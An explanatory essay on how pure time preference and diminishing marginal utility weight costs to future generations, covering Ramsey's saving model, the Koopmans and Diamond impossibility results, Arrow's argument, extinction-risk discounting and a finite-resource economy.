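# How discounting and diminishing marginal utility set the weight of future generations

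## The two weights on a future cost

Many public decisions shift costs and benefits between generations. A country that saves more makes its descendants richer at the expense of people alive now. A government that lets carbon emissions continue spares today's taxpayers the expense of cutting them but leaves later taxpayers a warmer climate. Economists commonly compare such outcomes with a social welfare function, a formula that turns a whole future path of living standards into one number. The most widely used formula adds up utility, a numerical measure of well-being, over all dates, after multiplying later utility by a smaller factor. This rule is called discounted utilitarianism. Its mathematics goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on national saving, and climate models such as DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, maximise a sum of this form.

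Under this rule, a cost in the distant future usually counts for little. The rule gives less weight to later utility. The people who bear the cost will also probably be richer than people today, so losing a given sum will hurt them less. Each effect can be expressed as a weight, and the product of the two weights is the present value of one unit of cost at the later date.

### From the objective to the weights

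Write c_t for consumption per person t years from now, and u(c) for the utility of consuming c. Among the policies open to society, the planner looks for the one with the largest value of

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt.

The discount factor e^(−ρt) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility at date t. Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which utility loses weight only because it comes later. (Some writers use δ for this rate.) At ρ = 1%, utility a century from now has a weight of 0.37, and at ρ = 0 utility counts equally at every date. A planner may set ρ above zero simply because they prefer the present, or because humanity might not survive. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a yearly probability of extinction affects expected well-being in the same way as a discount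 rate.

The simple form of W rests on some strong assumptions, which Greaves sets out in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the literature. These include that well-being depends on a single index of consumption (which in principle covers clean air and safety as well as food and housing), that policy does not alter the size of the population, and that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount. Greaves calls the last simplification "by any standards far from innocuous".

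Now take a small amount of consumption away from people at date t. Their utility falls by that amount times u'(c_t), the slope of the utility function, which economists call marginal utility. The planner then multiplies the lost utility by the discount factor. Each unit of cost at date t therefore lowers W by

e^(−ρt) u'(c_t).

The product of the two weights is the combined weight. Fries and Quante (2023) call it the "cost-to-value weight" in *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation*, a study of how DICE distributes climate costs over time. Population growth does not change it. With N people alive, the planner counts utility N times, but one unit of total consumption gives each person only 1/N of a unit, so the two effects cancel.

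### The shape of utility

Marginal utility normally falls as consumption rises, because an extra meal or an extra room matters less to someone who has plenty. A utility function with this property is concave. Most applied work uses the constant-elasticity form

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), with u(c) = ln c at η = 1.

Marginal utility is the slope of the utility function, c^(−η), so when consumption rises by one per cent, marginal utility falls by about η per cent. The parameter η (σ in some sources) is the elasticity of marginal utility. If consumption doubles, marginal utility halves at η = 1 and drops to a quarter at η = 2.

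Greaves recounts a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson that helps to interpret η. Someone takes money from a person with £50,000 and gives it to a person with £20,000, but part of the money is lost on the way. Anyone who thinks the transfer stops being worthwhile when 60% is lost has an η of 1. If they think it stops being worthwhile at 80%, their η is about 1.75. In W, the same parameter governs transfers between a time when people are rich and a time when they are poor.

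Concave utility can grow without limit, as logarithmic utility does, though more and more slowly. When η exceeds 1, however, utility saturates, because the formula gives negative numbers that rise towards zero. At η = 1.5, for instance, utility is −2/√c. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is −2, and even unlimited wealth could add no more than 2. Two more units of consumption would add that much if marginal utility stayed at today's level. The weight on rich generations shrinks even without saturation, since marginal utility also tends to zero under logarithmic utility, but saturation limits the total utility that growth can add. For any η of 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

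### The consumption discount rate

To see how fast the combined weight falls, take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

ln(combined weight) = −ρt + ln u'(c_t).

Differentiating with respect to time gives the proportional change per year. The discount factor contributes −ρ. Marginal utility contributes u''(c_t)/u'(c_t) times the yearly change in consumption. Multiply and divide this last term by c_t, and it splits into c_t u''(c_t)/u'(c_t), which is −η by definition, and the growth rate of consumption per person, g. The combined weight therefore changes at the rate −ρ − ηg, and the rate at which it falls is

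consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg.

Suppose ρ = 1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, so the consumption discount rate is 4% a year. After 100 years, the discount factor on utility is 0.37. Consumption has grown 7.4-fold, so marginal utility is 0.05 of its present level. The product is 0.018, so the planner would give up less than two cents today to prevent a loss of one dollar in a century. The fall in marginal utility accounts for most of the reduction in this example. A planner with ρ = 0, who values all generations' utility equally, would still discount their consumption at 3% a year. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares discounting across economics, biology and machine learning, makes the same distinction between pure time preference and the rate that policy analysts apply to consumption.

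The derivation uses only the planner's objective and a forecast of consumption, not interest rates or returns on capital, so it describes preferences. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) accordingly treats the choice of a discount rate as an explicit position on how income should be distributed across generations.

The return on investment matters when the planner also decides how much to save. Suppose capital returns 5% a year while the consumption discount rate is 4%. One unit saved today and consumed with its return a year later is worth about 1.01 units today, so the planner should save more. Extra saving lowers consumption now and raises it later, which increases g and therefore ρ + ηg. If the return stays at 5%, the discount rate reaches it when consumption grows at about 2.7% a year. The two rates are equal at an optimum because otherwise a small transfer between dates, in one direction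 or the other, would raise W.

Real economies may not be at the optimum, and the two rates are then used for different comparisons: the consumption discount rate for comparing a project with consuming the money now, and the return on capital for comparing it with other investments. If capital returns 5% and the consumption discount rate is 4%, a project that yields 4.5% is better than consuming the money now but worse than investing it elsewhere. Greaves uses this distinction to resolve an apparent contradiction between economists who derive the discount rate from ρ + ηg and economists who take it from the return on capital.

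### When the future is poorer

The discount factor shrinks with time whenever ρ is positive, but marginal utility shrinks only if consumption grows. If ρ stays at 1% and η at 1.5 but consumption falls by 1% a year, people a century from now will consume 0.37 times as much as people today, and a unit of consumption will be worth 4.5 times as much to them. The product of the two weights is about 1.65, so the planner would give up more than one and a half units today to save one unit then, even though ρ still reduces the weight on the future.

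Average growth may also be the wrong figure to use. Greaves notes that the costs of cutting emissions would fall mainly on the richest people alive today, while many of the benefits would go to the poorest people of the present and the future. The weight depends on how the beneficiary's consumption compares with the payer's. If the beneficiary lives a century from now and consumes three quarters as much as the payer, the combined weight under the same ρ and η is 0.57, about thirty times the 0.018 that average growth of 2% implies. A single index of consumption can also hide differences between particular goods. People who have more manufactured goods than we do but fewer clean rivers might value an extra clean river more than we would.

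Growth is also uncertain, and climate damage may be worst in the futures where growth is slow. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) accounts for this by recomputing ρ + ηg for each year of each simulated future. Damage in a simulation with weak growth then carries more weight than equal damage in the same year of one with strong growth, whereas a single fixed rate would give both the same weight.

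### Costs that grow with the economy

The weights so far apply to one unit of consumption, say a thousand dollars' worth. Economists often state climate costs as a percentage of output instead, and a given percentage of a larger economy is a larger sum. If a generation loses a small fixed share of its consumption, the number of units it loses is proportional to c_t. Multiplying c_t by the combined weight gives the weight on that share:

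e^(−ρt) c_t^(1−η).

The weight on a proportional loss falls at the rate ρ + (η − 1)g. With ρ = 1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, the rate is 2% a year, and after 100 years the weight is about 0.135, compared with 0.018 for the loss of a fixed sum. Under logarithmic utility, η = 1 and the rate is just ρ, because a generation that is seven times richer loses seven times as many units, but each unit matters one seventh as much. If η is below 1, growth makes a proportional loss weigh more.

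The table gives the weights after 100 years for ρ = 1% and η = 1.5, with today's consumption and today's weights equal to 1.

| Growth of consumption | Discount factor | Marginal utility | Combined weight | Weight on a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| none | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| −1% a year | 0.37 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 0.61 |

Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014) derived a well-known formula in which the damage from one more unit of emissions is proportional to current GDP. The proportion depends on discounting, the share of output that extra carbon destroys and how long carbon stays in the atmosphere. Because growth cancels out, the formula does not include forecasts of future output. Rezai and van der Ploeg, in *Intergenerational Inequality Aversion, Growth and the Role of Damages*, list the conditions under which such a rule is exactly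 optimal, including an η of 1, and then relax them.

One assumption they relax is that damage keeps pace with GDP. Their counterexample is sea dykes, which don't need to be higher just because a country produces more. If damage does not grow with the economy, the full rate ρ + ηg applies, and the weight after a century in the running example is 0.018. If damage rises by half a per cent for every one per cent of growth, the rate is ρ + (η − 0.5)g, or 3% a year, and the weight is 0.05. If damage keeps pace with GDP, the weight is 0.135. Even with ρ and η fixed, the weight can therefore differ by a factor of seven depending on how damage scales with GDP, which is an empirical question.

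### Large losses

The combined weight understates the harm of catastrophes because it uses marginal utility, the slope of the utility function, which is accurate only for small changes in consumption. When a generation loses a large amount L, each further unit lost hurts more than the one before, so the planner has to compute the whole difference, u(c_t) − u(c_t − L), before discounting it. At η = 1.5, the true loss of utility is 1.08 times the slope-based estimate when a generation loses 10% of its consumption, 1.7 times when it loses half, and 4.8 times when it loses 90%. The ratio grows without limit as the loss approaches all of consumption.

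The error has the opposite sign for gains. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, calculate that under logarithmic utility, using the slope to value a one-off gain of 10% overstates its value by about 5%. A programme that runs for two centuries raises a further difficulty, because the analyst needs a growth forecast to calculate ρ + ηg. If the programme is large enough to change the growth path, it is unclear whether the forecast should include that change.

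Dietz and Hepburn tested how much this matters by using DICE to evaluate a programme that would hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million from 2005 to 2205. They compared the full difference in welfare with the usual sum of discounted net benefits. With ρ = 1% and η = 0.5, the usual method undervalued the programme by about $25 trillion, roughly 30% of its true value. At η = 1, the full calculation gave a net benefit, while the usual method gave a net loss on two of the three growth paths they tried. The error at η = 0.5 is harder to dismiss, because the amounts at η = 1 were small and Dietz and Hepburn put little confidence in the sign of small values from such a model.

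Small-change analysis is still of some use for global policy. Greaves argues that if welfare has a single peak, the weights along any proposed path show whether a little more abatement (cutting emissions) would raise W, and hence whether the best policy calls for more or less abatement than the proposal. They do not show how much more or less.

### Three things that could be equal

Someone who complains that optimisation burdens generations unequally could mean that generations differ in their utility, in the share of income they pay, or in the weighted cost of a small change in policy. With the running example's parameters, people today have consumption of 1 and people in a hundred years have consumption of 7.4.

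Equal utility would require equal consumption. On the growing path, people today have a utility of −2 and future people have −0.74, so closing the gap would require people today to consume more and bequeath less. People who object to climate damage because it hurts future people rarely have this in mind.

Fries and Quante instead look at the cost share, which is what a generation spends on cutting emissions plus what it loses to climate damage, as a percentage of its GDP. If both groups have a cost share of 2%, their utilities still differ widely, and the poorer group loses about 2.7 times as much utility as the richer one, even before discounting for time.

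At the planner's optimum, the weighted cost of cutting emissions slightly more today equals the weighted damage avoided, summed over all later dates. The planner should cut more if the weighted damage avoided is greater than the weighted cost, and less if it is smaller. Suppose all the avoided damage falls in a hundred years, when each unit has a weight of 0.018. The planner then stops cutting when one more unit of cost today would prevent only 55 units of damage, because 55 times 0.018 is about 1. As shares of consumption, a cost of 0.1% today balances a loss of about 0.74% a hundred years from now.

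This condition determines the last unit of abatement. The two generations' total bills affect it only indirectly, because a generation with a heavy bill consumes less and so has a higher marginal utility. This effect is weak for bills of ordinary size. At η = 1.5, a bill of 5% of consumption raises a generation's weight by only 8%, while a century of growth at 2% cuts it by 95%. Fries and Quante overlook the effect when they call the optimisation indifferent to how the absolute burden falls over time.

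## Ramsey's saving nation

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He solved the problem first with every generation's utility counting equally and then with a constant rate of pure time preference, ρ. Without discounting, early generations have to save so much that some economists have taken the result as evidence that ρ must be above zero.

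### Saving without discounting

Ramsey imagined a community that lasts forever and whose population and tastes stay constant. It consumes or invests everything it produces. He ignored inequality within the community, wars, and any inventions that do not come with accumulating capital. He also assumed that no later generation would selfishly spend the savings it inherited.

If utility counts equally at all dates, its sum over an endless future is usually infinite, and a planner cannot choose between two infinite totals. Ramsey's way round this was to suppose that utility has a ceiling, which he called Bliss. People might reach it because they have all the goods they could want, or because further capital would add nothing to output. They might also approach it for ever without quite arriving. With B for Bliss, the planner minimises the total shortfall

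∫ (B − u(c_t)) dt,

which is finite if society approaches Bliss fast enough. Any path that stays well below Bliss has an infinite shortfall, so the nation must save something. Leaving aside changes in the amount of work people do, Ramsey's rule for how much is

saving × u'(c) = B − u(c).

John Maynard Keynes, who edited the journal that published the article, gave Ramsey a short argument for the rule. Suppose the nation saves £300 a year and then, for one year, saves £1 less. It will need an extra 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day, to accumulate the capital it would otherwise have had. It then follows the same path as before, about a day late. Over all time it enjoys 1/300 of a year less of Bliss and 1/300 of a year more of its present standard of living, so it loses (B − u(c))/300. In return it gains the marginal utility of the extra £1 of consumption. At the optimum the gain equals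 the loss, and multiplying both by 300 gives the rule.

Ramsey illustrated the rule with an invented scale of utility for a family.

| Consumption a year | Utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

Ramsey headed the first column "family income", but *フランク・ラムゼー覚書*, a Japanese essay on him, points out that he must have meant consumption. A family with an income of £500 that saves £300 consumes £200, which gives it a utility of 3. Ramsey fitted a parabola to the first three rows and found that marginal utility at £200 is 1/60 per pound. The rule holds because saving times marginal utility (300 × 1/60 = 5) equals the shortfall in utility (8 − 3 = 5). If the family saved only £200, it would consume £300, where the parabola gives a marginal utility of 1/300 per pound. Saving times marginal utility would be 0.67,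 far below the shortfall of 4, so the family should save more.

Ramsey admitted that this rate of saving is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". He was also struck that the interest rate does not appear in the rule. On Keynes's argument, it is absent because a nation that falls a day behind gives up a day of Bliss for a day of its present life, and the difference between the two is the same whether capital earns 2% or 10%.

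If utility has constant elasticity and η is above 1, utility rises towards zero, so B = 0. The rule then becomes saving = c/(η − 1), which is 1/η of income. At η = 1.5, the nation saves two thirds of its income, twice as much as it consumes.

### Adding a constant discount rate

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible", but he analysed it in the second part of the article. Keynes's shortcut no longer works, because the lost day of Bliss lies far in the future and now counts for less than a day of the present. The planner instead compares consumption at neighbouring dates. At the optimum the consumption discount rate, ρ + ηg, equals the return on capital r, so consumption grows at the rate

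g = (r − ρ)/η.

To find the saving share, suppose that all income comes from capital and that capital always returns r. If the nation saves a share s of its income, its capital grows at the rate sr. On the best path, capital and consumption grow at the same rate. If capital grew more slowly, it would eventually run out, and if it grew faster, people could have consumed more at every date. Setting sr equal to (r − ρ)/η gives

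s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

In Ramsey's own version, which includes wages, the share applies only to income from capital. When ρ is zero, r cancels and the share is again 1/η.

Ramsey also noticed that a planner who discounts behaves like one who does not discount but whose marginal utility falls faster, so one can "translate our discounting of the future into a discounting of high incomes". To do this, one raises marginal utility to the power r/(r − ρ), which for constant-elasticity utility means multiplying η by the same factor. If r = 5%, a planner with ρ = 1% and η = 1.5 saves 53% of income, and so does a planner with ρ = 0 and η = 1.875. Consumption grows at 2.7% a year under both. An observer could not tell from the two nations' saving which planner gave less weight to later people and which gave less weight to richer people. The distinction matters when consumption falls, because later people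 are then poorer.

Ramsey insisted that the rate be constant because he assumed that successive generations share the same preferences. Suppose that every generation discounts utility at 3% a year for its first fifty years and at 1% after that. For a planner in 1928, both 2000 and 2050 lie beyond the first fifty years, so utility in 2050 has 0.61 of the weight of utility in 2000. People alive in 2000 apply the 3% rate to the same interval, so they give utility in 2050 a weight of 0.22. They will therefore want to consume capital that the planner intended for 2050. With a constant rate, the planner and the people alive in 2000 agree on the relative weight of the two years. Economists now call this property time consistency, as Attanasio notes in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. Each generation then wants to carry out the plan it inherits, provided it expects its successors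 to do the same.

Ramsey's illustrative discount rate was probably ¾ per cent. A digitised text of the article gives it as "about 3 per cent", probably because the scan lost part of the fraction. Ramsey says that the rate halves the weight of utility every hundred years, which requires about 0.7% a year. At 3%, only 5% of the weight would remain after a century.

If ρ exceeds the interest rate, the formula gives a negative g. Marginal utility rises at the rate ρ − r and consumption falls towards bare subsistence, while the nation uses up its capital and then borrows as much as lenders allow. Ramsey ended the article with a similar result for families who discount at different rates. In the long run, the descendants of families whose rate is below the interest rate reach Bliss, while those of the other families live at subsistence even though capital is productive.

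### How low discounting burdens early generations

A low rate has the opposite effect. In *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Partha Dasgupta applied the saving formula to the values of ρ and η that three economists used in their work on climate change, assuming a 5% return on capital. The last column below follows from his growth rates.

| Parameters | ρ | η | Saving share | Growth a year | Consumption after 100 years (start = 1) |
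|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.3% | 28 |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% | 2.0% | 7.4 |
| Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% | 134 |

Under Stern's parameters, the first generation would consume 2% of what it produced so that people a century later could consume 134 times as much as it did. Under Nordhaus's parameters, the first generation would consume 60%. If both nations began with the same capital, consumption would be lower under Stern's parameters for about 117 years. Even the people consuming 134 times as much as the first generation would therefore consume less than their counterparts under Nordhaus's parameters.

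A planner who hardly discounts can create far more inequality between generations than one who discounts at 3%, with the early generations being the poor ones. This complicates the view that discounting makes a planner unfair. Dasgupta traces this inequality to the productivity of capital. People today can turn one unit of forgone consumption into more than one unit for their descendants, but their descendants can't send anything back. Concern for equality may therefore be a reason to discount later utility, to offset the advantage later generations get from compound growth.

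The figures depend on a model of a very simple economy, and Dasgupta calls 98% outlandish. He thinks 40% is high but possible, since China has saved 40 to 45% of its income in recent years. The model's saving rates are only loosely comparable with those in national accounts, because his version counts education, health and ecosystems as capital. Spending on schools is therefore saving in this sense, even if national accounts record it as consumption.

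### Higher η and technical progress

Those who want to keep ρ near zero can reduce the required saving by choosing a higher η. Later generations are richer, so a planner who cares more about inequality requires less saving from earlier ones. At ρ = 0.1% and r = 5%, raising η from 1 to 2.45 cuts the saving share from 98% to 40%, the same share as with Nordhaus's ρ of 3% and η of 1. With either the higher η or Nordhaus's values, consumption grows at 2% and the consumption discount rate is 5%.

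The two planners would disagree if consumption were expected to fall. If it fell by 1% a year, the planner with ρ = 3% and η = 1 would give one unit of consumption a century from now a weight of 0.14, while the planner with ρ = 0.1% and η = 2.45 would give it a weight of about 10.5. A high η therefore reduces what people should sacrifice for richer descendants and increases what they should sacrifice for poorer ones, whereas a high ρ reduces both. This is a good reason to prefer η as the remedy, but a high η also favours redistribution among people alive today. A planner with η = 2.45 would take money from someone with £50,000 and give it to someone with £20,000 even if 88% of the money were lost on the way.

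Changing the utility function can accommodate almost any view of how much to save. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, cite a theorem by Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz about paths on which consumption never falls and nobody could gain without someone else losing. Under an assumption about technology, for each such path there is a utility function that makes it the unique best one without discounting. High saving rates are therefore evidence against particular combinations of ρ and η, and do not rule out ρ = 0 by themselves. But a planner who picks η only to get a moderate saving rate is no longer using it to measure how much an extra unit of consumption matters to the rich and the poor.

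Appealing to technical progress is a different kind of reply, because it changes the assumptions about the economy but not the ethics. Ramsey saw that inventions are a reason to save more if they create new needs, which raises Bliss, but a reason to save less if they let people produce more with less effort, because descendants will be better off anyway.

The second effect can be large. Suppose technology raises income per person by 2% a year, extra capital has diminishing returns, and 30% of national income goes to the owners of capital. In the long run, consumption also grows at 2%, so the return on capital, r, settles at ρ plus 2% times η. The value of capital is then 0.3/r times yearly income, and making it grow at 2% a year requires saving a share of income equal to 0.3 × 0.02/r. For Cline's parameters, r is 3% and the share is 20%. Nordhaus's parameters give 12% and Stern's give 29%,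 all far below the shares in Dasgupta's table.

A nation that starts with less capital than this would have to save more until it reached that level. The saving shares would also be higher if capital were defined more broadly. If counting education and natural resources raises capital's share of income to two thirds, Stern's parameters imply a saving share of 63%. But most of the extreme result for ρ near zero comes from assuming that a nation can accumulate capital for ever without the return on it falling, and that people get richer only by saving.

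Solar and wind power have become so much cheaper that cutting emissions now requires less sacrifice than economists feared in the 1990s. Chichilnisky and colleagues conclude that the argument from excessive sacrifice is becoming weaker for climate policy.

### Equal treatment over an endless future

The case for ρ = 0 rests on impartiality. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that the value of people's happiness does not depend on when they live. He accepted that a utilitarian may give less weight to posterity when an action's effects, or even the existence of future people, are uncertain. Ramsey attributed the wish to discount to "the weakness of the imagination". Later theorems appeared to show that such impartiality is impossible if the future has no end.

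Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over endless consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. A preference is impatient if it favours having the better of two outcomes first. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists the postulates:

- Continuity: a small enough change in a programme changes its value only slightly.
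- Sensitivity: what happens in the first period can make a difference.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of first-period options does not depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later programmes does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programmes begin with the same period, deleting it and moving the rest forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

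The simplest case shows how these assumptions lead to discounting. Suppose the value of a programme is the utility of its first period plus β times the value of the rest. Stationarity requires the same β at every date. If every period has a utility of 1, the value V satisfies V = 1 + βV. This gives V = 1/(1 − β) when β is between 0 and 1, but when β = 1 the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies.

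Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, made the conflict with equal treatment explicit, using a proof he credited to Menahem Yaari. Suppose a planner wants a numerical measure of welfare with three properties. Swapping the utilities of two generations should leave welfare unchanged. Welfare should rise if one generation gains and none loses (monotonicity). And the measure should be continuous, so that paths close to each other have similar values.

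On some paths, one generation has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. By equal treatment, such a path has the same value whether the fortunate generation is the first or the millionth. Two paths count as close if they agree over a long initial stretch, so as the fortunate generation moves later, the path gets closer to one on which everybody has 0. By continuity, its value must approach the value of that all-zero path. But its value doesn't change, so the two values must be equal. This contradicts monotonicity, because one generation is better off than on the all-zero path and nobody is worse off.

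A defender of equal treatment can object that this measure of closeness already neglects the distant future, since a difference counts as small merely because it comes late. Diamond also considered a stricter measure, the largest difference in utility in any single period. By that measure, the path with one fortunate generation never comes close to the path of zeros, so the short proof fails, but the three properties still conflict.

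The theorems concern a measure that ranks every conceivable endless path, which a planner may not need. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans pointed out that Ramsey had already avoided the dilemma by considering only paths that approach Bliss fast enough, because all the others are clearly worse. A measure that treats all dates equally exists for that smaller set. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed another option, which is to compare the running totals of two paths and prefer the one whose total is ahead from some date onwards. If the lead keeps switching between the two paths, this method does not rank them.

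Koopmans found that these solutions do not always work. In his model with a growing population, a planner can treat generations equally when comparing welfare per person. But if each generation's welfare also counts in proportion to its size, the weight on later dates grows without limit, and no best path exists unless the planner discounts. He concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". Elsewhere in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he argued that economists should find out what a welfare rule recommends before they adopt it.

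The theorems may not have been meant to settle how to treat future generations. Chichilnisky and colleagues note that Koopmans set out in 1960 to describe an individual consumer's impatience, and that Diamond later argued against applying such results to the welfare of future generations if they would rule out equal treatment. People who put off a pleasure bear the burden of waiting themselves, but a planner who discounts is deciding how much other people matter.

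### Arrow's limit on self-sacrifice

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, treated Koopmans's result as a moral argument and restated it in terms of sacrifice. Suppose only the first generation can make a certain investment, and each unit it gives up provides a small benefit to every later generation for ever. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, so however much the first generation gives up, short of its whole income, it should give up more.

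Arrow knew that such an investment is artificial, so he also gave what he called the "weak Koopmans argument", which does not need it. The estimates of η he considered reasonable were 1.5 or less. By Ramsey's formula, a planner with ρ = 0 would then want every generation to save at least two thirds of its income. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that ρ must be positive.

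He noted that even Ramsey had once seemed to agree, telling a private society in Cambridge that the "present value at compound interest" of the world's distant end was "almost nothing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Ramsey gave that talk in February 1925, three years before he condemned discounting in print. The talk is therefore poor evidence that Ramsey doubted his 1928 position.

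Arrow drew on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that morality does not always oblige people to do what would be best from an impartial standpoint. On this view, a generation may recognise that all generations matter equally and still decline to sacrifice itself completely for the others. In Arrow's model, each generation gives its own utility full weight and gives the utility of every later generation the same lower weight. He cited a survey in which people valued benefits a hundred years away only slightly more than benefits two hundred years away, a result that fits this model better than a constant discount rate.

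These preferences are not time-consistent. The first generation wants the second to treat the third as its equal, but the second favours itself once it is choosing. Each generation has to guess what its successors will do with the capital it leaves them, so saving becomes a game between generations. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this game in 1968. Arrow pointed out that, with constant-elasticity utility, the outcome looks much like what a single planner with a constant ρ would choose, even though no generation discounts at a constant rate.

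This is a plausible account of why people may keep something for themselves, but it gives less support to a positive ρ in public policy. When a government compares two projects whose costs and benefits all fall on later generations, the present generation sacrifices nothing, and by Arrow's principle the government should treat those later generations alike. A constant positive ρ would favour the earlier ones.

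Arrow tentatively suggested a ρ of about 1%. With η = 1.5, this gives a consumption discount rate of just under 3% if consumption grows at 1.2% a year, and 4% if it grows at 2%. But this does little to answer his own objection, because in the earlier example with a 5% return, a ρ of 1% lowers the saving rate only from two-thirds to 53%. Lowering it to 30% with η = 1.5 would require a ρ of 2.75%, and utility a century from now would then have only 6% of the weight of utility today.

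### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Chichilnisky and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Arrow, who had discussed the subject with one of them, Peter Hammond, at Stanford. They start from a thought experiment in which an impartial person chooses a policy without knowing whose life they will lead, with an equal chance of being anyone. For a finite population, this person maximises average expected utility. With infinitely many people, the thought experiment fails because no lottery can give each person the same positive chance of being chosen.

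They solve this by recognising that humanity will not last for ever. They point to physical dangers that people can do little about, such as the gradual brightening of the sun, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Each generation therefore has some probability of existing. The impartial person has an equal chance of being anyone, provided that person's generation exists, so a generation with a 60% chance of existing gets a weight of 0.6. The planner maximises the sum of all generations' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that humanity survives until that generation is born.

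If the danger is constant at a yearly rate h, this probability is e^(−ht), which is the discount factor with ρ = h. The planner still values a distant life as much as a present one, and the lower weight reflects only the chance that nobody will be alive then. Because h is constant, the plan is time-consistent.

Their theorem requires that utility have both an upper and a lower limit, that people who never exist count as zero, and that the expected number of people who will ever live be finite. The last condition deals with the problem that Koopmans found in growing populations. If the population grows at a constant rate for ever, extinction risk must exceed that rate to meet the condition. A yearly risk of 0.1% is enough for a stable population but not for one that grows by 0.2% a year. Constant-elasticity utility with η of 1 or more has no lower limit, so it fails the first condition unless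 the planner sets a floor under consumption.

This answers the claim that equal treatment is incoherent, at least for a world with these risks. It also limits how high ρ can be. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, equal to Stern's ρ, implies a 10% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. At Arrow's 1% the chance would be 63%, and at the 3% that Nordhaus used in 1994 it would be 95%. Anyone who favours one of the higher rates but thinks extinction is less likely than that needs another justification for most of the rate.

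Policy can also change some risks of extinction. Chichilnisky and colleagues exclude these risks and base their discount factor only on dangers that people cannot affect. If a policy lowers the risk of extinction, the planner should count the extra chance of future lives as a benefit, which a fixed ρ would omit.

Discounting for extinction risk does little to answer Arrow's objection that early generations would have to sacrifice too much. In Dasgupta's calculation, a ρ of 0.1% with η = 1 leaves the first generation with 2% of its income to live on, whatever the reason for choosing that ρ. A planner who discounts only for extinction therefore needs a higher η, or technical progress, to keep the demands on early generations reasonable.

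## An economy that lives on a finite resource

Ramsey's nation could always turn saving into more income, so its early generations were poorer than later ones if there was no discounting. In an economy that depends on a fixed stock of a resource, whatever one generation uses is unavailable to the next. Consumption must therefore fall eventually, and a positive rate of pure time preference adds to the disadvantage of later generations.

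### Eating a fixed stock

Suppose a constant population produces nothing and lives on a stock S that neither grows nor spoils. A planner chooses how much the population consumes at each date, with total consumption over all dates equal to S.

Uneaten cake earns no return, so at the optimum the consumption discount rate, ρ + ηg, is zero and the combined weight is the same at every date. Consumption therefore changes at the rate g = −ρ/η. If it starts at c_0 and falls at that rate for ever, it adds up to c_0 × η/ρ. Setting this equal to S gives c_0 = (ρ/η)S, and the best path is

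c_t = (ρ/η) S e^(−(ρ/η)t).

| ρ | η | Share of the stock eaten in the first century | Consumption after 100 years (start = 1) | Consumption after 500 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 2 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 |

With ρ = 1% and η = 1, people five centuries from now consume less than a hundredth of what people consume today. An extra unit would matter to them 148 times as much, but the discount factor is 1/148, so the combined weight is the same as today. These two effects cancel at every date and for every η. The planner therefore has no reason to move any consumption from the first generation to the twentieth, although the first is far richer.

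A higher η makes consumption decline more slowly but never stops the decline. A lower ρ does the same, and it reduces what the first generations consume. At η = 1, a planner with ρ = 0.1% sets initial consumption at a tenth of the level that a planner with ρ = 1% would choose. Consumption under the lower rate overtakes consumption under the higher rate after about 256 years.

If ρ = 0 and the world will last T years, the best path gives everyone the same consumption, S/T a year. If the future has no end, there is no best path. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* credits the proof to the mathematician David Gale. Because utility is concave, moving some consumption from a date with more to a date with less raises total utility, so no unequal path can be best. The only equal path is zero consumption forever, since the resource is finite, and that is the worst path.

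At η = 0.5, for example, spreading the cake evenly over twice as many years raises total utility by 41%, whatever the original number of years. The planner can always raise the total by spreading the cake more thinly, but a planner who kept doing so would never eat. Comparing the running totals of two paths, as von Weizsäcker proposed, does not help, since the improved path stays ahead for ever once the transfer is complete. Maximin, which ranks policies by how well off the worst-off generation is, gives no guidance either, because consumption gets arbitrarily close to zero on every path in this economy, so all paths tie.

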